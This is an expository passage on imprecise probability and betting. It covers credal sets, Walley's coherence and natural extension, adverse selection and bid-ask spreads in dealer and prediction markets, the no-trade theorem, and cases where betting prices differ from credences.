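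If the original prices allow a sure loss, the method makes E(f) infinite for every gamble f. At her three prices for the ship, Vera loses 0.1 on each set of tickets, and she is prepared to buy any number of sets. Paying 1,000 for a single ticket would lose her at most 1,000, which is better than the certain loss of 1,000.1 on 10,001 sets, so by Miranda's second assumption she should accept that price. The same reasoning justifies any price for any gamble, much as any conclusion follows from contradictory premises in classical logic.

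### Credal sets and the envelope theorem

Probabilities return at this point, but as a set. A credal set is a set of probability functions that represents one agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee, each of whose members has precise credences. To find the committee that matches Vera's prices, admit every probability function p that values each gamble at her buying price or more:

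M = {p : E_p(f) ≥ L(f) for every gamble f she has priced},

where E_p(f) is the expected value of f according to p. Her prices avoid sure loss exactly when M has at least one member. By the envelope theorem, they satisfy Walley's coherence exactly when

L(f) = min {E_p(f) : p in M} for every gamble f she has priced.

Vera's prices for the ship leave M empty, because three probabilities of at least 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 can't add up to 1. For her original marble prices, M contains every probability function that gives red at least 0.3 and yellow at least 0.2. The lowest probability any of these functions gives "red or yellow" is 0.5, so natural extension raises her price for it from 0.4 to 0.5.

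Buying prices set at the minimum expectation over a credal set are safe from sure loss for much the same reason as coherent two-sided prices, since no purchase has a negative expected gain according to any member of the set. The converse can be shown geometrically by representing each gamble as a point with one coordinate for its payout in each outcome. The gambles Vera accepts form a cone, and if none of them is a sure loss, the cone does not overlap the region where all coordinates are negative. A flat surface can then separate the two, and its slope gives a probability function under which no gamble she accepts has a negative expected gain. *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* uses this result, the separating-hyperplane theorem, as its main tool and traces it in earlier work, including Smith's 1961 paper.

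The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement describes the result as an exact analogue of de Finetti's version of the Dutch book theorem, with more reasonable premises. For an agent that has priced every gamble, Walley's coherence reduces to three rules:

- L(f) is at least the lowest payout of f.
- L(λf) = λL(f) for any λ > 0.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

The third rule holds because the committee member who values f least need not be the one who values g least. When prices are two-sided, the rule becomes an equation, which for tickets is the addition axiom of probability. An agent's prices become two-sided if, for every gamble, it accepts either the gamble or its opposite. This condition extends complementarity from tickets to all gambles. An agent that is free to refuse both must still satisfy the inequality, but not the equation.

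### An urn with unknown proportions

Bradley's urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and 70 are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. Suppose Vera's committee has one member for each possible composition. Every member gives red a probability of 0.3, but their probabilities for yellow range from 0 to 0.7, and each gives blue the remainder.

| Ticket | Buying price | Selling price | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
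| Red | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Yellow or blue | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Red or blue | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |

Vera has a single price at which she will either buy or sell a bet on red, and another for a bet on "yellow or blue". She refuses both sides of a bet on yellow at any price between 0 and 0.7. She will pay nothing for a ticket on yellow and nothing for a ticket on blue, yet she will pay 0.7 for one ticket that covers both. Destercke and Dubois (2014), in *Special Cases*, give a shortcut for natural extension when an agent has buying and selling prices for each separate outcome. The buying price for a claim is either the sum of the buying prices of the outcomes it includes or 1 minus the sum of the selling prices of those it excludes, whichever is larger. For "yellow or blue", these are 0 + 0 and 1 − 0.3, where 0.3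 is the selling price for red, so the buying price is 0.7.

Walley's coherence does not require this much caution. If Vera suspects that between 25 and 45 of the marbles are yellow, she can set a buying price of 0.25 and a selling price of 0.45 for the yellow ticket, and the same prices for the blue one. She can also buy or sell either ticket at 0.35, as someone with precise probabilities would. All three price lists are coherent in Walley's sense, and none allows a sure loss.

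Buying and selling prices do not fully determine a credal set. Some theorists, including Isaac Levi, require credal sets to have no gaps, so that a committee whose members say 0.1 and 0.9 must also have members who say 0.5. Bradley objects that someone who knows a coin is strongly biased, but not in which direction, may be able to rule out 0.5. Filling the gap does not change any buying or selling price, because the lowest and highest values stay the same, so a bookie who saw only Vera's prices could not tell whether she had ruled out 0.5.

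Even a full list of ticket prices can leave some of an agent's trades undetermined. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) considers an agent who judges that, in a football match, a home win is no more probable than not, a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The resulting buying and selling prices are 1/3 and 1/2 for a win, 1/4 and 1/2 for a draw, and 0 and 1/3 for a loss. A second agent could have the same six prices without making any of the three judgements. Its credal set would be larger and would include a function that makes a draw more probable than a win, giving a win 1/3, a draw 1/2 and a loss 1/6.

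If each agent can trade a ticket on a draw for a ticket on a win, the first agent values the trade at 0 or more, because it thinks a win is at least as probable as a draw. The second agent's lower prevision for the trade is −1/6, so it may refuse unless someone adds 1/6. Agents with precise beliefs who agree on the probabilities of the outcomes cannot differ in this way, because those probabilities fix the expected value of every gamble. Wheeler gives this difference between precise and imprecise beliefs as the reason the modern theory starts from gambles instead of probabilities of events.

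### What follows without complementarity

Bradley derives the third rule for tickets from dominance, transitivity and the package principle, without using complementarity, his fourth condition. The same argument showed that Vera was committed to paying 0.5 for a ticket on A, since she would pay 0.2 for a ticket on docking before noon and 0.3 for one on docking after noon. It works for any two incompatible claims X and Y, so L(X or Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y).

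This property is superadditivity. By a parallel argument, the selling price of "X or Y" is at most the sum of the separate selling prices. If complementarity also holds, each ticket's buying and selling prices are equal, and the two inequalities together give the addition axiom.

Bradley concludes that the agent's buying prices have the structure of minima over a credal set. But Destercke and Dubois point out that superadditive prices may have no credal set, so superadditivity alone does not guarantee this structure. Suppose Vera would pay nothing for a ticket on a single colour but 0.8 for each of "red or yellow", "red or blue" and "yellow or blue". These prices are superadditive, because the rule applies only to incompatible claims and any two of the 0.8 tickets overlap. Yet the three 0.8 tickets cost 2.4 in total and exactly two of them pay out 1 each, so she loses 0.4.

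Bradley's premises do exclude these prices, because accepting them would bring the package principle into conflict with dominance, as paying 0.6 for each of A and not-A did. His conditions are therefore stronger than the property he derives from them. Full coherence in Walley's sense also assumes that stakes can be scaled down, so that an agent willing to buy two identical tickets at some price will buy one. None of the three conditions states this assumption.

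He also makes a stronger claim, that the prices always form a belief function. This is a kind of lower probability from the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. A belief function divides a total weight of 1 among claims, and the price of a claim is the weight on it plus the weight on every stronger claim that entails it. Vera's first price list for the urn fits this description, with a weight of 0.3 on red and 0.7 on "yellow or blue", and nothing to divide the 0.7 between the two colours. To find the weights in general, Bradley uses the formula

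m(X) = L(X) − Σ m(Y), summed over all claims Y that are strictly stronger than X.

This formula always produces numbers, but a belief function requires that none of them be negative, and Bradley does not show this.

Walley had already published a counterexample. Someone tosses a coin twice, and heads has a probability of 0.5 each time, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. For instance, the tosser might place the coin so that the second result always matches the first, or always differs from it. The buying prices for "heads first", "heads second" and "at least one head" are all 0.5. The last price is no higher because, if the results always match, both are tails half the time. Each of the four possible pairs of results has a buying price of 0.

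By Bradley's formula, "heads first" and "heads second" each get a weight of 0.5. Both entail "at least one head", whose price is 0.5, so its weight must be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Because this weight is negative, the prices do not form a belief function. An agent with these prices can still satisfy Bradley's three conditions by weakly preferring one set of bets to another only when every probability function in Walley's credal set gives it at least as high an expected value. The claim fails even with three outcomes, since the prices for the football match give "win, draw or loss" a weight of −1/12. Bradley's defence of refusal does not depend on the claim, and without it agents that refuse bets have more freedom than he thought.

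### The agent that never trades

In the extreme case of this freedom, which Corsato and colleagues call the vacuous prevision, the agent pays no more for a gamble than its lowest payout and sells it for no less than its highest. If a ticket pays 1 when an uncertain event occurs and 0 otherwise, the agent buys it at 0 and sells it at 1. The agent's credal set contains every probability function, and its buying prices are the minimum expected payouts over that set, so they satisfy Walley's coherence. Statisticians use the same assignment to represent complete ignorance. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, says that if he knew nothing about a quantity, he would put the prior probability of any hypothesis about it "between 0 and 1".

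No bookie can make money from this agent. It accepts a ticket only if the ticket is free or the bookie pays the agent to take it, and it sells a ticket only for at least 1, the most the ticket can return. A bookie who wants a profit would accept neither condition, so in practice the agent never trades.

An agent that is coherent in Walley's sense may still be a poor reasoner. It could know that 30 of the 100 marbles are red and refuse to pay 0.01 for a ticket on red, giving up an average gain of 0.29. Miranda distinguishes internal rationality, which is consistency among an agent's own prices, from external rationality, which is consistency with the evidence. Walley's coherence concerns only internal rationality, and he acknowledged that it may be too weak to characterise rational reasoning fully.

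By ignoring the evidence, this agent gives up only the gains it might have made. It is just as safe from sure loss as the precise believer who trades yellow at 0.35, and so is every agent with Walley-coherent prices in between. Avoiding sure loss therefore does not by itself require precise probabilities. Any reason an agent should narrow its spread has to come from its evidence or from the gains it would miss by refusing bets.

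## Adverse selection: why a coherent single price loses money to informed traders

An agent may also have reason to widen its spread because some of the people who accept its prices may know more than it does. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, calculated how wide the spread has to be. They modeled a specialist, a dealer who quotes prices for a stock on an exchange. The specialist is risk-neutral, has no trading costs and faces enough competition to bring the expected profit on each trade to zero. Customers arrive anonymously, one at a time, and each may buy one share, sell one share or leave. Some are informed traders, and the others trade for reasons unrelated to the stock's value, such as a promotion or a lost job.

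The model is simplest with a ticket in place of the stock. Suppose Vera has a credence of 0.5 in A and quotes prices to whoever comes along. A share m of her customers know whether the ship docked, so they buy if it did and sell if it did not. The rest buy or sell at random, with equal probability. The chance that the next customer wants to buy is

- m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2 if A is true, since every informed customer buys and so do half of the others;
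- (1 − m)/2 if A is false, since only uninformed customers buy.

Vera thinks A is as likely to be true as false, so by Bayes' rule the probability of A given that a customer wants to buy is (1 + m)/2. That is the average value of the tickets she sells, so it is the lowest price at which she can sell without losing money on average. By the same reasoning, a ticket that a customer wants to sell her is worth (1 − m)/2 on average, so that is the most she can pay. The spread between the two prices is m.

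If one customer in five is informed, Vera sells at 0.6 and buys at 0.4. Suppose she trades with 100 customers, each betting on a different ship. The 20 informed customers gain 0.4 each, which costs her 8. The other 80 pay 0.1 too much when they buy and receive 0.1 too little when they sell, which earns her 8 and covers that loss.

At a single price of 0.5, the uninformed customers break even on average and each informed customer gains 0.5, so Vera loses an average of m/2 per trade, or 0.1 when m is 0.2. Her expected loss is the same at any single price between 0 and 1. At 0.7, for example, an informed customer gains 0.3 if the ship docked and 0.7 if it did not, which averages 0.5, while the uninformed customers lose as much on average by buying as they gain by selling.

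### Losing on average without a Dutch book

Vera loses this money even though her prices of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for not-A are coherent. The man from the harbour profits because he would have made a different trade if the ship had stayed at sea. A bookie who makes a Dutch book needs to know only the agent's prices, because the same trades profit whatever has happened. Coherence protects Vera from that sure loss, but not from someone who knows more than she does.

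If all her customers are informed, she loses 0.5 per trade whether or not the ship docked. Even this certain loss is not a Dutch book, because the losing trade is a purchase in one outcome and a sale in the other. The loss results from her policy of letting the customer choose whether to buy or sell.

Vera can follow the laws of probability and still lose money by quoting a single price. Her credence in A is 0.5 before anyone approaches her, 0.6 if the next customer wants to buy and 0.4 if the next customer wants to sell. These credences are consistent with one another, and her break-even prices are 0.6 for selling and 0.4 for buying. If she sells at 0.5, she is using the credence she had before the request to price a trade that happens only after it. A trader with precise beliefs can therefore quote a spread.

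The founders of the Dutch book argument noticed the difficulty. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, quotes Ramsey's warning that offering someone a bet may change their opinion, and de Finetti's admission that people who accept bets may have better information or even know the outcome. De Finetti thought this would lead to game theory.

Vera also learns from each trade. After she sells a ticket at 0.6, her credence in A is 0.6, and her next break-even prices are 0.5 and about 0.69. With m at 0.2, every customer purchase multiplies her odds on A by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, and every customer sale divides them by 1.5. If the ship did dock, her credence passes 0.95 once customers' purchases outnumber their sales by eight, which takes 40 trades on average. With m at 0.1, her first spread is half as wide, but passing 0.95 takes 150 trades on average. Informed customers make quoting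 more expensive at first, but their trades also bring the price closer to the truth.

### When quoting stops

Vera has recovered her losses because her uninformed customers trade at any price. Glosten and Milgrom also considered customers who leave when the price is bad. Suppose the ticket's value to each uninformed customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, because some need cash now and others would rather save. If Vera sells at a price of a, only a fraction 1 − a of them will buy.

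Her expected loss to informed buyers is then (m/2)(1 − a), and her expected gain from uninformed buyers is (1 − m)(1 − a)(a − 0.5). Setting the two equal gives a = 0.5/(1 − m). Her buying price is 1 − a, so the spread is m/(1 − m) instead of m.

| Share of informed customers | Buying and selling prices if the others always trade | Buying and selling prices if the others can leave | Uninformed customers who still trade |
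|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.29 and 0.71 | 57% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.17 and 0.83 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 | 0% |

When half of Vera's customers are informed, the market closes. Suppose she begins by selling at 0.75, the right price if all her uninformed customers stay. Many of them leave, so a larger share of the remaining buyers are informed, and the tickets people want to buy are worth 0.83 on average. If she raises her price to 0.83, more uninformed customers leave, and she has to charge 0.875, then 0.9, and so on towards 1. She ends up buying at 0 and selling at 1, like the agent that knows nothing about A and never trades, although her credence is still 0.5.

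Glosten and Milgrom identify this with the "lemons" problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. His main example was used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, which lowers the price buyers will pay.

A market can also close on only one side. In Glosten and Milgrom's example, a stock is worth either 1 or 11. If the higher value has a probability of 0.1 and 30% of customers are informed, their equations give no selling price at which the specialist breaks even, but the specialist can still buy at about 1.49. Once a market has closed, it tends to stay closed, because trading would have revealed the information that keeps people away. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone might do better if the specialist accepted losses on some trades and made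 up for them on others.

### The no-trade theorem

If nobody has any reason to trade except information, even a small private advantage can stop trade completely. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved this under four assumptions:

- Before anyone receives private information, no further trade could benefit one person without harming another, so nobody still needs insurance or cash.
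- Nobody likes risk for its own sake.
- Everyone agrees on how likely each piece of evidence would be if A were true and if A were false.
- When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that each party finds it acceptable. Everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Under these assumptions, people agree to a trade only if each expects to end up exactly as well off as without it. If they all dislike risk even slightly, they do not trade. The theorem holds even if people start with different opinions about A, provided they have already made whatever bets those differences justified.

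Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet that both sides at first want to accept. In a version with tickets, the harbour log contains one of five entries, and Vera and the stranger each have partial information about which one.

| Entry | Probability of the entry | Probability of A given the entry | What Vera would know | What the stranger would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
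| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The actual entry is 3, and the stranger offers to sell Vera a ticket on A for 0.5. She wants to buy because A has a probability of 2/3 given her information, and he wants to sell because it is 1/3 given his.

Vera might consider what she can learn from his offer. If the entry were 4, he would know only that it was 4 or 5, so he would give A a probability of 4/9 and still want to sell. She therefore seems to learn nothing from his offer, and she still wants to buy.

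But the stranger can reason about Vera too. If the entry were 5, she would know it and refuse to buy. So if he knew that the entry was 4 or 5 and saw that she was willing to buy, he could conclude that it was 4. A would then have a probability of 0.75, and he should refuse to sell. Vera can follow this reasoning, so if he is still willing to sell, she can conclude that the entry is 3 and the ticket is worth exactly what he is asking. She then has nothing to gain on average, and if she dislikes risk at all she will refuse.

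The economist Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. The result also explains why Glosten and Milgrom need some customers with other motives. They point out that without such customers, the specialist's spread would be wide enough to prevent all trade.

People do bet with each other, so at least one of the assumptions must often fail. They may enjoy gambling, need to hedge a risk or not follow a chain of reasoning as long as Vera's. They may also disagree from the start and not yet have bet on it. Morris studied two people in that position who each receive a private signal about A and must accept or refuse a bet at a price that someone else sets. With the signals in his main example, their disagreement has to be large to overcome the fear of a better-informed opponent. They never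 bet unless one person's initial odds on A are more than four times the other's. If Vera began with a credence of 0.6 and the stranger with 0.4, the ratio would be 2.25, and they would not bet at any price. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, they would sometimes bet.

### Market makers that must always quote

Some automated market makers never refuse. The economist Robin Hanson designed one for prediction markets, where people trade tickets on future events. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, has the market maker display a current probability for A, which anyone may change. A person who changes it from r to r′ receives

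b ln(r′/r) if A is true, and b ln((1 − r′)/(1 − r)) if A is false,

where b is a number that sets the size of the stakes. A negative amount is a payment to the market maker. Moving the probability is equivalent to buying or selling tickets at a price that changes as the person trades. For very small trades, the buying and selling prices are the same.

Such a market maker loses money to informed traders, but its total loss is limited. If one trader moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and another moves it from 0.7 to 0.9, their payments add up to what a single trader would have received for moving it from 0.5 to 0.9, so the number of traders doesn't affect the loss. Starting from 0.5, the market maker can lose at most b ln 2, or about 0.69 if b is 1.

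At a fixed price of 0.5, someone who knows that A is true gains 5 by buying ten tickets from Vera and 50 by buying 100. Hanson's rule raises the price with each purchase. With b set to 1, ten tickets cost 9.31, so the buyer gains 0.69, and buying more adds almost nothing. An agent who makes the classical commitment to accept stakes of any size at one price can lose an unlimited amount to an informed trader, but the agent can drop that commitment without ever refusing to trade.

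Hanson expected a sponsor to pay for these losses in return for better probability estimates. If the sponsor starts the market at its own credences and accepts the market's final estimate, its expected cost is at most b times the entropy of those credences, a measure of how uncertain they are. This upper bound is 0.69b for a credence of 0.5 and 0.33b for a credence of 0.9. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) describes such a loss as either adverse selection or a subsidy to traders who correct the price.

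On cryptocurrency exchanges, the people who supply the money usually want a profit. They deposit two tokens in a shared pool, and a formula sets the price according to how much of each token the pool holds. This price changes only when someone trades. If the market price moves elsewhere, arbitrageurs can trade at the old price until the pool catches up. Jason Milionis and colleagues measured the cost by comparing the pool with a portfolio that makes the same adjustments at current market prices, and called the shortfall loss-versus-rebalancing. From their formula, as *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) restates it, a pool that keeps half its value in each token loses money at a rate of

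(σ²/8) × the value of the pool,

where σ is the volatility of the price. With a volatility of 5% a day, the pool loses about 0.03% of its value a day, or roughly 11% a year, before counting the fees that traders pay.

Those fees work like a spread because traders pay more when they buy and receive less when they sell. In *Not All LPs Are Equal*, Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fees covered trading losses on Uniswap, a large exchange of this kind, from February to November 2025. They valued each trade at prices on another exchange, Binance, 15 seconds later, and counted the fees as income. The largest loss was $5.4 million, or about $1.15 per $10,000 traded, in an Ethereum pool that charged 0.05% to trade ether against the dollar-linked token USDC. An older pool for the same pair that charged 0.3% gained $0.9 million, or about $9.32 per $10,000. Higher fees generally helped,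 though several pools that charged 0.3% still lost money.

Even here, some depositors could refuse trades by adding money just before the ones they wanted and withdrawing it seconds later. In the pool with the largest loss, depositors who left their money in place lost about $1.51 per $10,000 traded, more than the pool's average. This estimate relies on identifying short-term deposits by account, so it misses people who spread their activity over several accounts. It also leaves out transaction costs, which matter most to those who move their money often.

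### Returns to people who post odds

People who post odds on a betting exchange also face strangers who may know more, but they choose their own prices. Whelan (2026), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, studied Betfair, where every bet is between a customer who posts an offer (the maker) and another who accepts it (the taker). Nobody has to offer both sides of a bet at one price.

Whelan's model of the exchange has no informed traders. People disagree about the probability of an outcome, but their average opinion is correct. Those with the most extreme opinions accept an existing offer to be sure of getting their bet. Those with more moderate opinions post an offer at better odds and risk finding no one to accept it. Some people close to the average may do neither.

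The model implies that takers earn less than makers, and that takers lose most on long shots. Suppose a ticket is worth 0.1 and a taker pays 0.11 for it. The taker loses 0.01 on a stake of 0.11, or about 9%, while the maker gains 0.01 on a stake of 0.89, or about 1%.

To test this, Whelan used records of more than 200,000 football matches from 2022 to 2024 that show the available offers every second. He compared each trade with the offers just before it to tell who had posted the offer (the maker) and who had accepted it (the taker). On 902,568 bets placed just before kick-off on a home win, an away win or a draw, takers lost 2.5% on average and makers gained 0.6%, after Betfair's 2% commission on winnings. On about 2.1 million bets on the number of goals, takers lost 2.2% and makers gained 2%. Takers lost more on bets that were less likely to win, as the model predicts. The size of those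 losses is weaker evidence for the model, because Whelan chose its level of disagreement to match the data.

Posting odds before a match was therefore not costly on average. Betfair may still have had informed traders, because makers can charge for that risk through their spread. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, makers would break even however many informed traders there were. Whelan also warns that his figures cover only offers that someone accepted. Someone who starts posting odds may find that others quickly take the bad offers and leave the good ones waiting in a queue.

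About 87 minutes into a match, takers lost around 70% on the least likely outcomes, and makers who had posted bets on long shots lost almost as much. Takers' better information cannot fully explain the makers' losses, because takers who backed long shots lost too. Whelan suggests that people overestimate the chance of a late comeback.

Makers can also profit where some traders have inside information. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* reports that US authorities charged a member of the military with insider trading in 2026 for allegedly using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The bets were on Polymarket, the largest prediction market. Yet *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, examined 588 million trades there and found that successful traders tended to post offers and unsuccessful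 ones to accept them.

Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, explains a similar pattern on Kalshi, a US prediction market, using 41.6 million trades. Informed trading had a larger effect on prices in "single-name" markets than in broad ones, but spreads were only slightly wider and makers earned twice as much per contract. Traders bet too often on "yes" in markets that mostly ended in "no", and makers gained more from these mistakes than they lost to informed traders. Whelan, Bürgi and Deng, in *Makers and Takers*, also found very large average losses for buyers of Kalshi contracts priced below 10 cents. In their model, the makers are the informed side, which reverses the roles in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

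Makers also protect themselves by choosing when and where to quote. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) examines about 24 hours of trading in Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would rise or fall over five minutes. Makers gained $45,300 and ordinary customers lost $66,700. In the paper's model, makers survive by keeping their quotes outside the range into which news is likely to move the price, so informed traders go to an automated market maker like Hanson's, which cannot refuse to trade with them. The sample includes no automated market maker, so it does not test whether informed traders move to one. But other research cited in the paper found that Polymarket makers sharply reduce the amounts they offer when a five-minute contract is about to end and the result is still close.

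## What a refusal reveals about belief: hidden information or imprecise probability

Suppose 40% of Vera's customers know whether the ship docked. Her credence in A is 0.5, and to break even she buys tickets at 0.3 and sells them at 0.7. Her neighbour Wim has the same two prices. He ignores what his customers know, but his credal set contains every probability of A from 0.3 to 0.7, and he trades only when no probability in the set gives the trade an expected loss. Vera has a precise probability and maximizes expected utility, which Wim can't do without a single probability for A. Someone who saw only their trades couldn't detect this difference, because both turn down the same bets.

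### Offers that change opinions

Ramsey considered betting a basically sound way to measure belief, but he compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which can disturb the field. Morris finds similar worries in other early writers. Émile Borel observed that a large bet in poker suggests a good hand, so the bet changes the judgement it is about. De Finetti remarked on better-informed opponents in a footnote he added in 1964 to a 1937 work. A later textbook imagines someone telling a group of meteorologists that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.95. If they are all eager to bet, the speaker has good reason to reconsider that probability.

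Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, work out which belief a bet does measure. Roughly, an agent should buy a ticket on A only if the price is no higher than

P(A would be true if the agent bought the ticket, given that the agent has the chance to buy it).

This equals the agent's credence in A if being offered the bet gives no evidence about A and the bet has no effect on A. Either condition can fail. Vera's credence in A falls when a stranger offers to sell her a ticket, and someone who is confident of falling asleep tonight may lie awake because they bet on it.

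An agent may refuse a bet even when the offer leaves its credence unchanged. In one example, a bookie asks Vera to agree to a price and reveals only afterwards whether she is buying or selling. Her credence stays at 0.5, because he might want either side. She still suspects that he knows more than she does, so she declines. This is the two-sided price of the classical Dutch book argument, and her reason for refusing it has nothing to do with imprecise belief.

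A defender of using bets to measure belief could point out that thermometers also work only within a certain range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that there is no range of claims for which bets reliably measure belief, since the offer of a bet can in principle be evidence about any claim.

### How caution depends on the opponent

If Vera refuses bets because of what other people may know, her prices should depend on whom she is betting with. Morris models this formally. Vera and the stranger start with different credences, which both know, and each privately sees a signal s between 0 and 1. The signal multiplies a person's odds on A by s/(1 − s), so high signals favour A. Someone else sets the price, and they trade only if both accept.

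Vera buys only if her signal is at least b, and the stranger sells only if his signal is at most k. Each learns from the other's acceptance. His willingness to sell multiplies her odds on A by k/(2 − k), which is less than 1, and her willingness to buy multiplies his by (1 + b)/(1 − b), which is more than 1. At the signals b and k, both must break even at the same price. That requires

Vera's initial odds ÷ the stranger's initial odds = (1 + 1/b) × (1 + 1/(1 − k)).

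Since b and k lie between 0 and 1, each bracket is greater than 2, so the agents never bet unless their initial odds differ by more than a factor of four.

Suppose Vera starts with a credence of 0.75 and the stranger with 0.25, so their odds differ by a factor of nine. At a price of 0.5, both b and k are 0.5, and they bet about 19% of the time. If neither considered what the other's acceptance implied, they would bet about 53% of the time.

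A signal of 0.5 leaves Vera's credence at 0.75, but she will pay this stranger at most 0.5 for a ticket. If his initial opinion had been 0.1, she would pay up to 0.7, because his willingness to sell would depend more on that opinion and less on his signal. Wim's buying price stays at 0.3 whoever is selling, since his credal set concerns only the ship. So an observer who could change the opponent, and tell both neighbours about the change, might be able to distinguish Vera from Wim.

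Hidden information can also lead to refusals that no pair of buying and selling prices describes. In Morris's simplest example, each person gets either a good or a bad signal. The good signal has a probability of 2/3 if A is true and 1/3 if A is false. Vera starts with a credence of 5/6 in A, and the stranger starts with 1/2. After a bad signal, Vera's credence falls to 5/7, or about 0.71. The table shows whether she then buys.

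| Price | When the stranger is willing to sell | What the ticket is worth to Vera if he sells | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Only after a bad signal | 0.56 | No |
| 0.69 | After either signal | 0.71 | Yes |
| 0.60 | Only after a bad signal | 0.56 | No |
| 0.50 | Only after a bad signal | 0.56 | Yes |

At 0.69 the stranger sells whatever his signal was, so Vera learns nothing from his acceptance. At 0.60 he keeps the ticket if his signal was good, because it is worth 2/3 to him. If he sells at that price, both their signals were bad, so the ticket is worth only 5/9 to her. She buys at prices up to 5/9 and from 2/3 to 5/7, but not between 5/9 and 2/3.

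Wim would never behave like this, because anyone who will buy a ticket at 0.69 based only on beliefs about the ship will also buy it at 0.60. Refusals with such a gap would therefore be evidence of strategic caution. But the absence of a gap would not be evidence against it, because Morris shows that the gap disappears when signals vary continuously and their strength changes smoothly enough. Vera then has an ordinary buying price and selling price. Morris also has to assume that when several patterns of acceptance are stable, people follow the one with the most betting.

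Whether people refuse a bet also depends on how far they reason. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses a betting game in which players in all but one position expect to gain from betting if they consider only their own information. But if they reason as Vera did about the harbour log, they all refuse. People who stopped partway through that reasoning would accept bets that others with the same probabilities refused.

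### Prices that are not beliefs

People who choose their own prices may want a spread even when they don't suspect the other side of having inside information. Suppose Vera values a ticket at exactly 0.5, and her next customer has no inside information but is equally likely to value it at anything from 0 to 1. If she sells at a, her average gain is (a − 0.5) × (1 − a), which is highest when a is 0.75. Her best buying price is likewise 0.25. She would sell at 0.6 if the customer named that price and she could not bargain, so this kind of spread disappears when someone else sets the price.

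The economist Leamer (1986), in *Bid-Ask Spreads for Subjective Probabilities*, discussed such motives and still thought spreads worth publishing. He proposed that scientific authors post buying and selling prices for tickets on claims that later events could settle, and let readers trade at those prices. He rejected a single price for both buying and selling because de Finetti's game, which uses one, is unfair to whoever sets the price, and he expected authors to avoid it. Journals could create a currency for these trades, called "smarts". He hoped the prices would converge over time and show how much a field had learned.

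Leamer offered the market's first ticket, which paid out if a journal adopted his scheme by 1990. He would buy it at 0.00001 and sell it at 0.02. These prices may have been the lower and upper limits of his probability that a journal would do so. But his potential customers included journal editors, who could buy the ticket and then adopt the scheme, so he had a reason not to sell too cheaply even if his beliefs were precise. He conceded that strategic considerations would affect the prices people announced.

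Strategy can also affect how prices change as news arrives. In *Dutch Books and Conditional Probability* (1994), Border and Segal treated setting odds as a move in a game against bettors. They found that equilibrium odds need not follow conditionalization, the rule that Lewis's Dutch book supports. In *Coherent Odds and Subjective Probability* (1997), they concluded that the betting rates people announce when they behave strategically are prices for lottery tickets, and that it is a mistake to read them as probabilities.

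Even a price at which someone will both buy and sell can differ from that person's credence. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane argued this in 1990, in an article called "When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief". Their reason was that money may be worth more in some states of the world than in others. Suppose Vera's credence in A is 0.5, but she owns part of the cargo. If the ship docked she will be rich, and an extra euro will be worth only half as much to her. She breaks even on a ticket at a price x when

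0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 × x,

which makes x equal to 1/3. Her price for a ticket on not-A is 2/3. These prices are coherent, but someone who took them for credences would be wrong about both. An observer who doesn't know about the cargo has no way to correct the error. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, lists unobservable background risk of this kind among the reasons why beliefs in a game may look imprecise, along with distortions caused by risk aversion.

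*When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), by Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, gives a more extreme case. (This is a different Bradley from the one who defends agents that refuse.) Someone tosses a fair coin and then offers a bet on heads. If the coin landed heads, a trickster has secretly replaced all the money with perfect forgeries. The offer is the same either way, so the bettor's credence in heads should stay at 0.5. But a ticket on heads can only lose real money or win fake money, so the bettor should not pay anything for it. The size of the real stake depends on the result, and the bettor cannot see the stake. In a milder version, the bettor makes two real bets on heads if the coin landed tails, but one real bet and one hallucinated bet if it landed heads. The break-even price for a ticket is then 1/3, although the credence is still 0.5.

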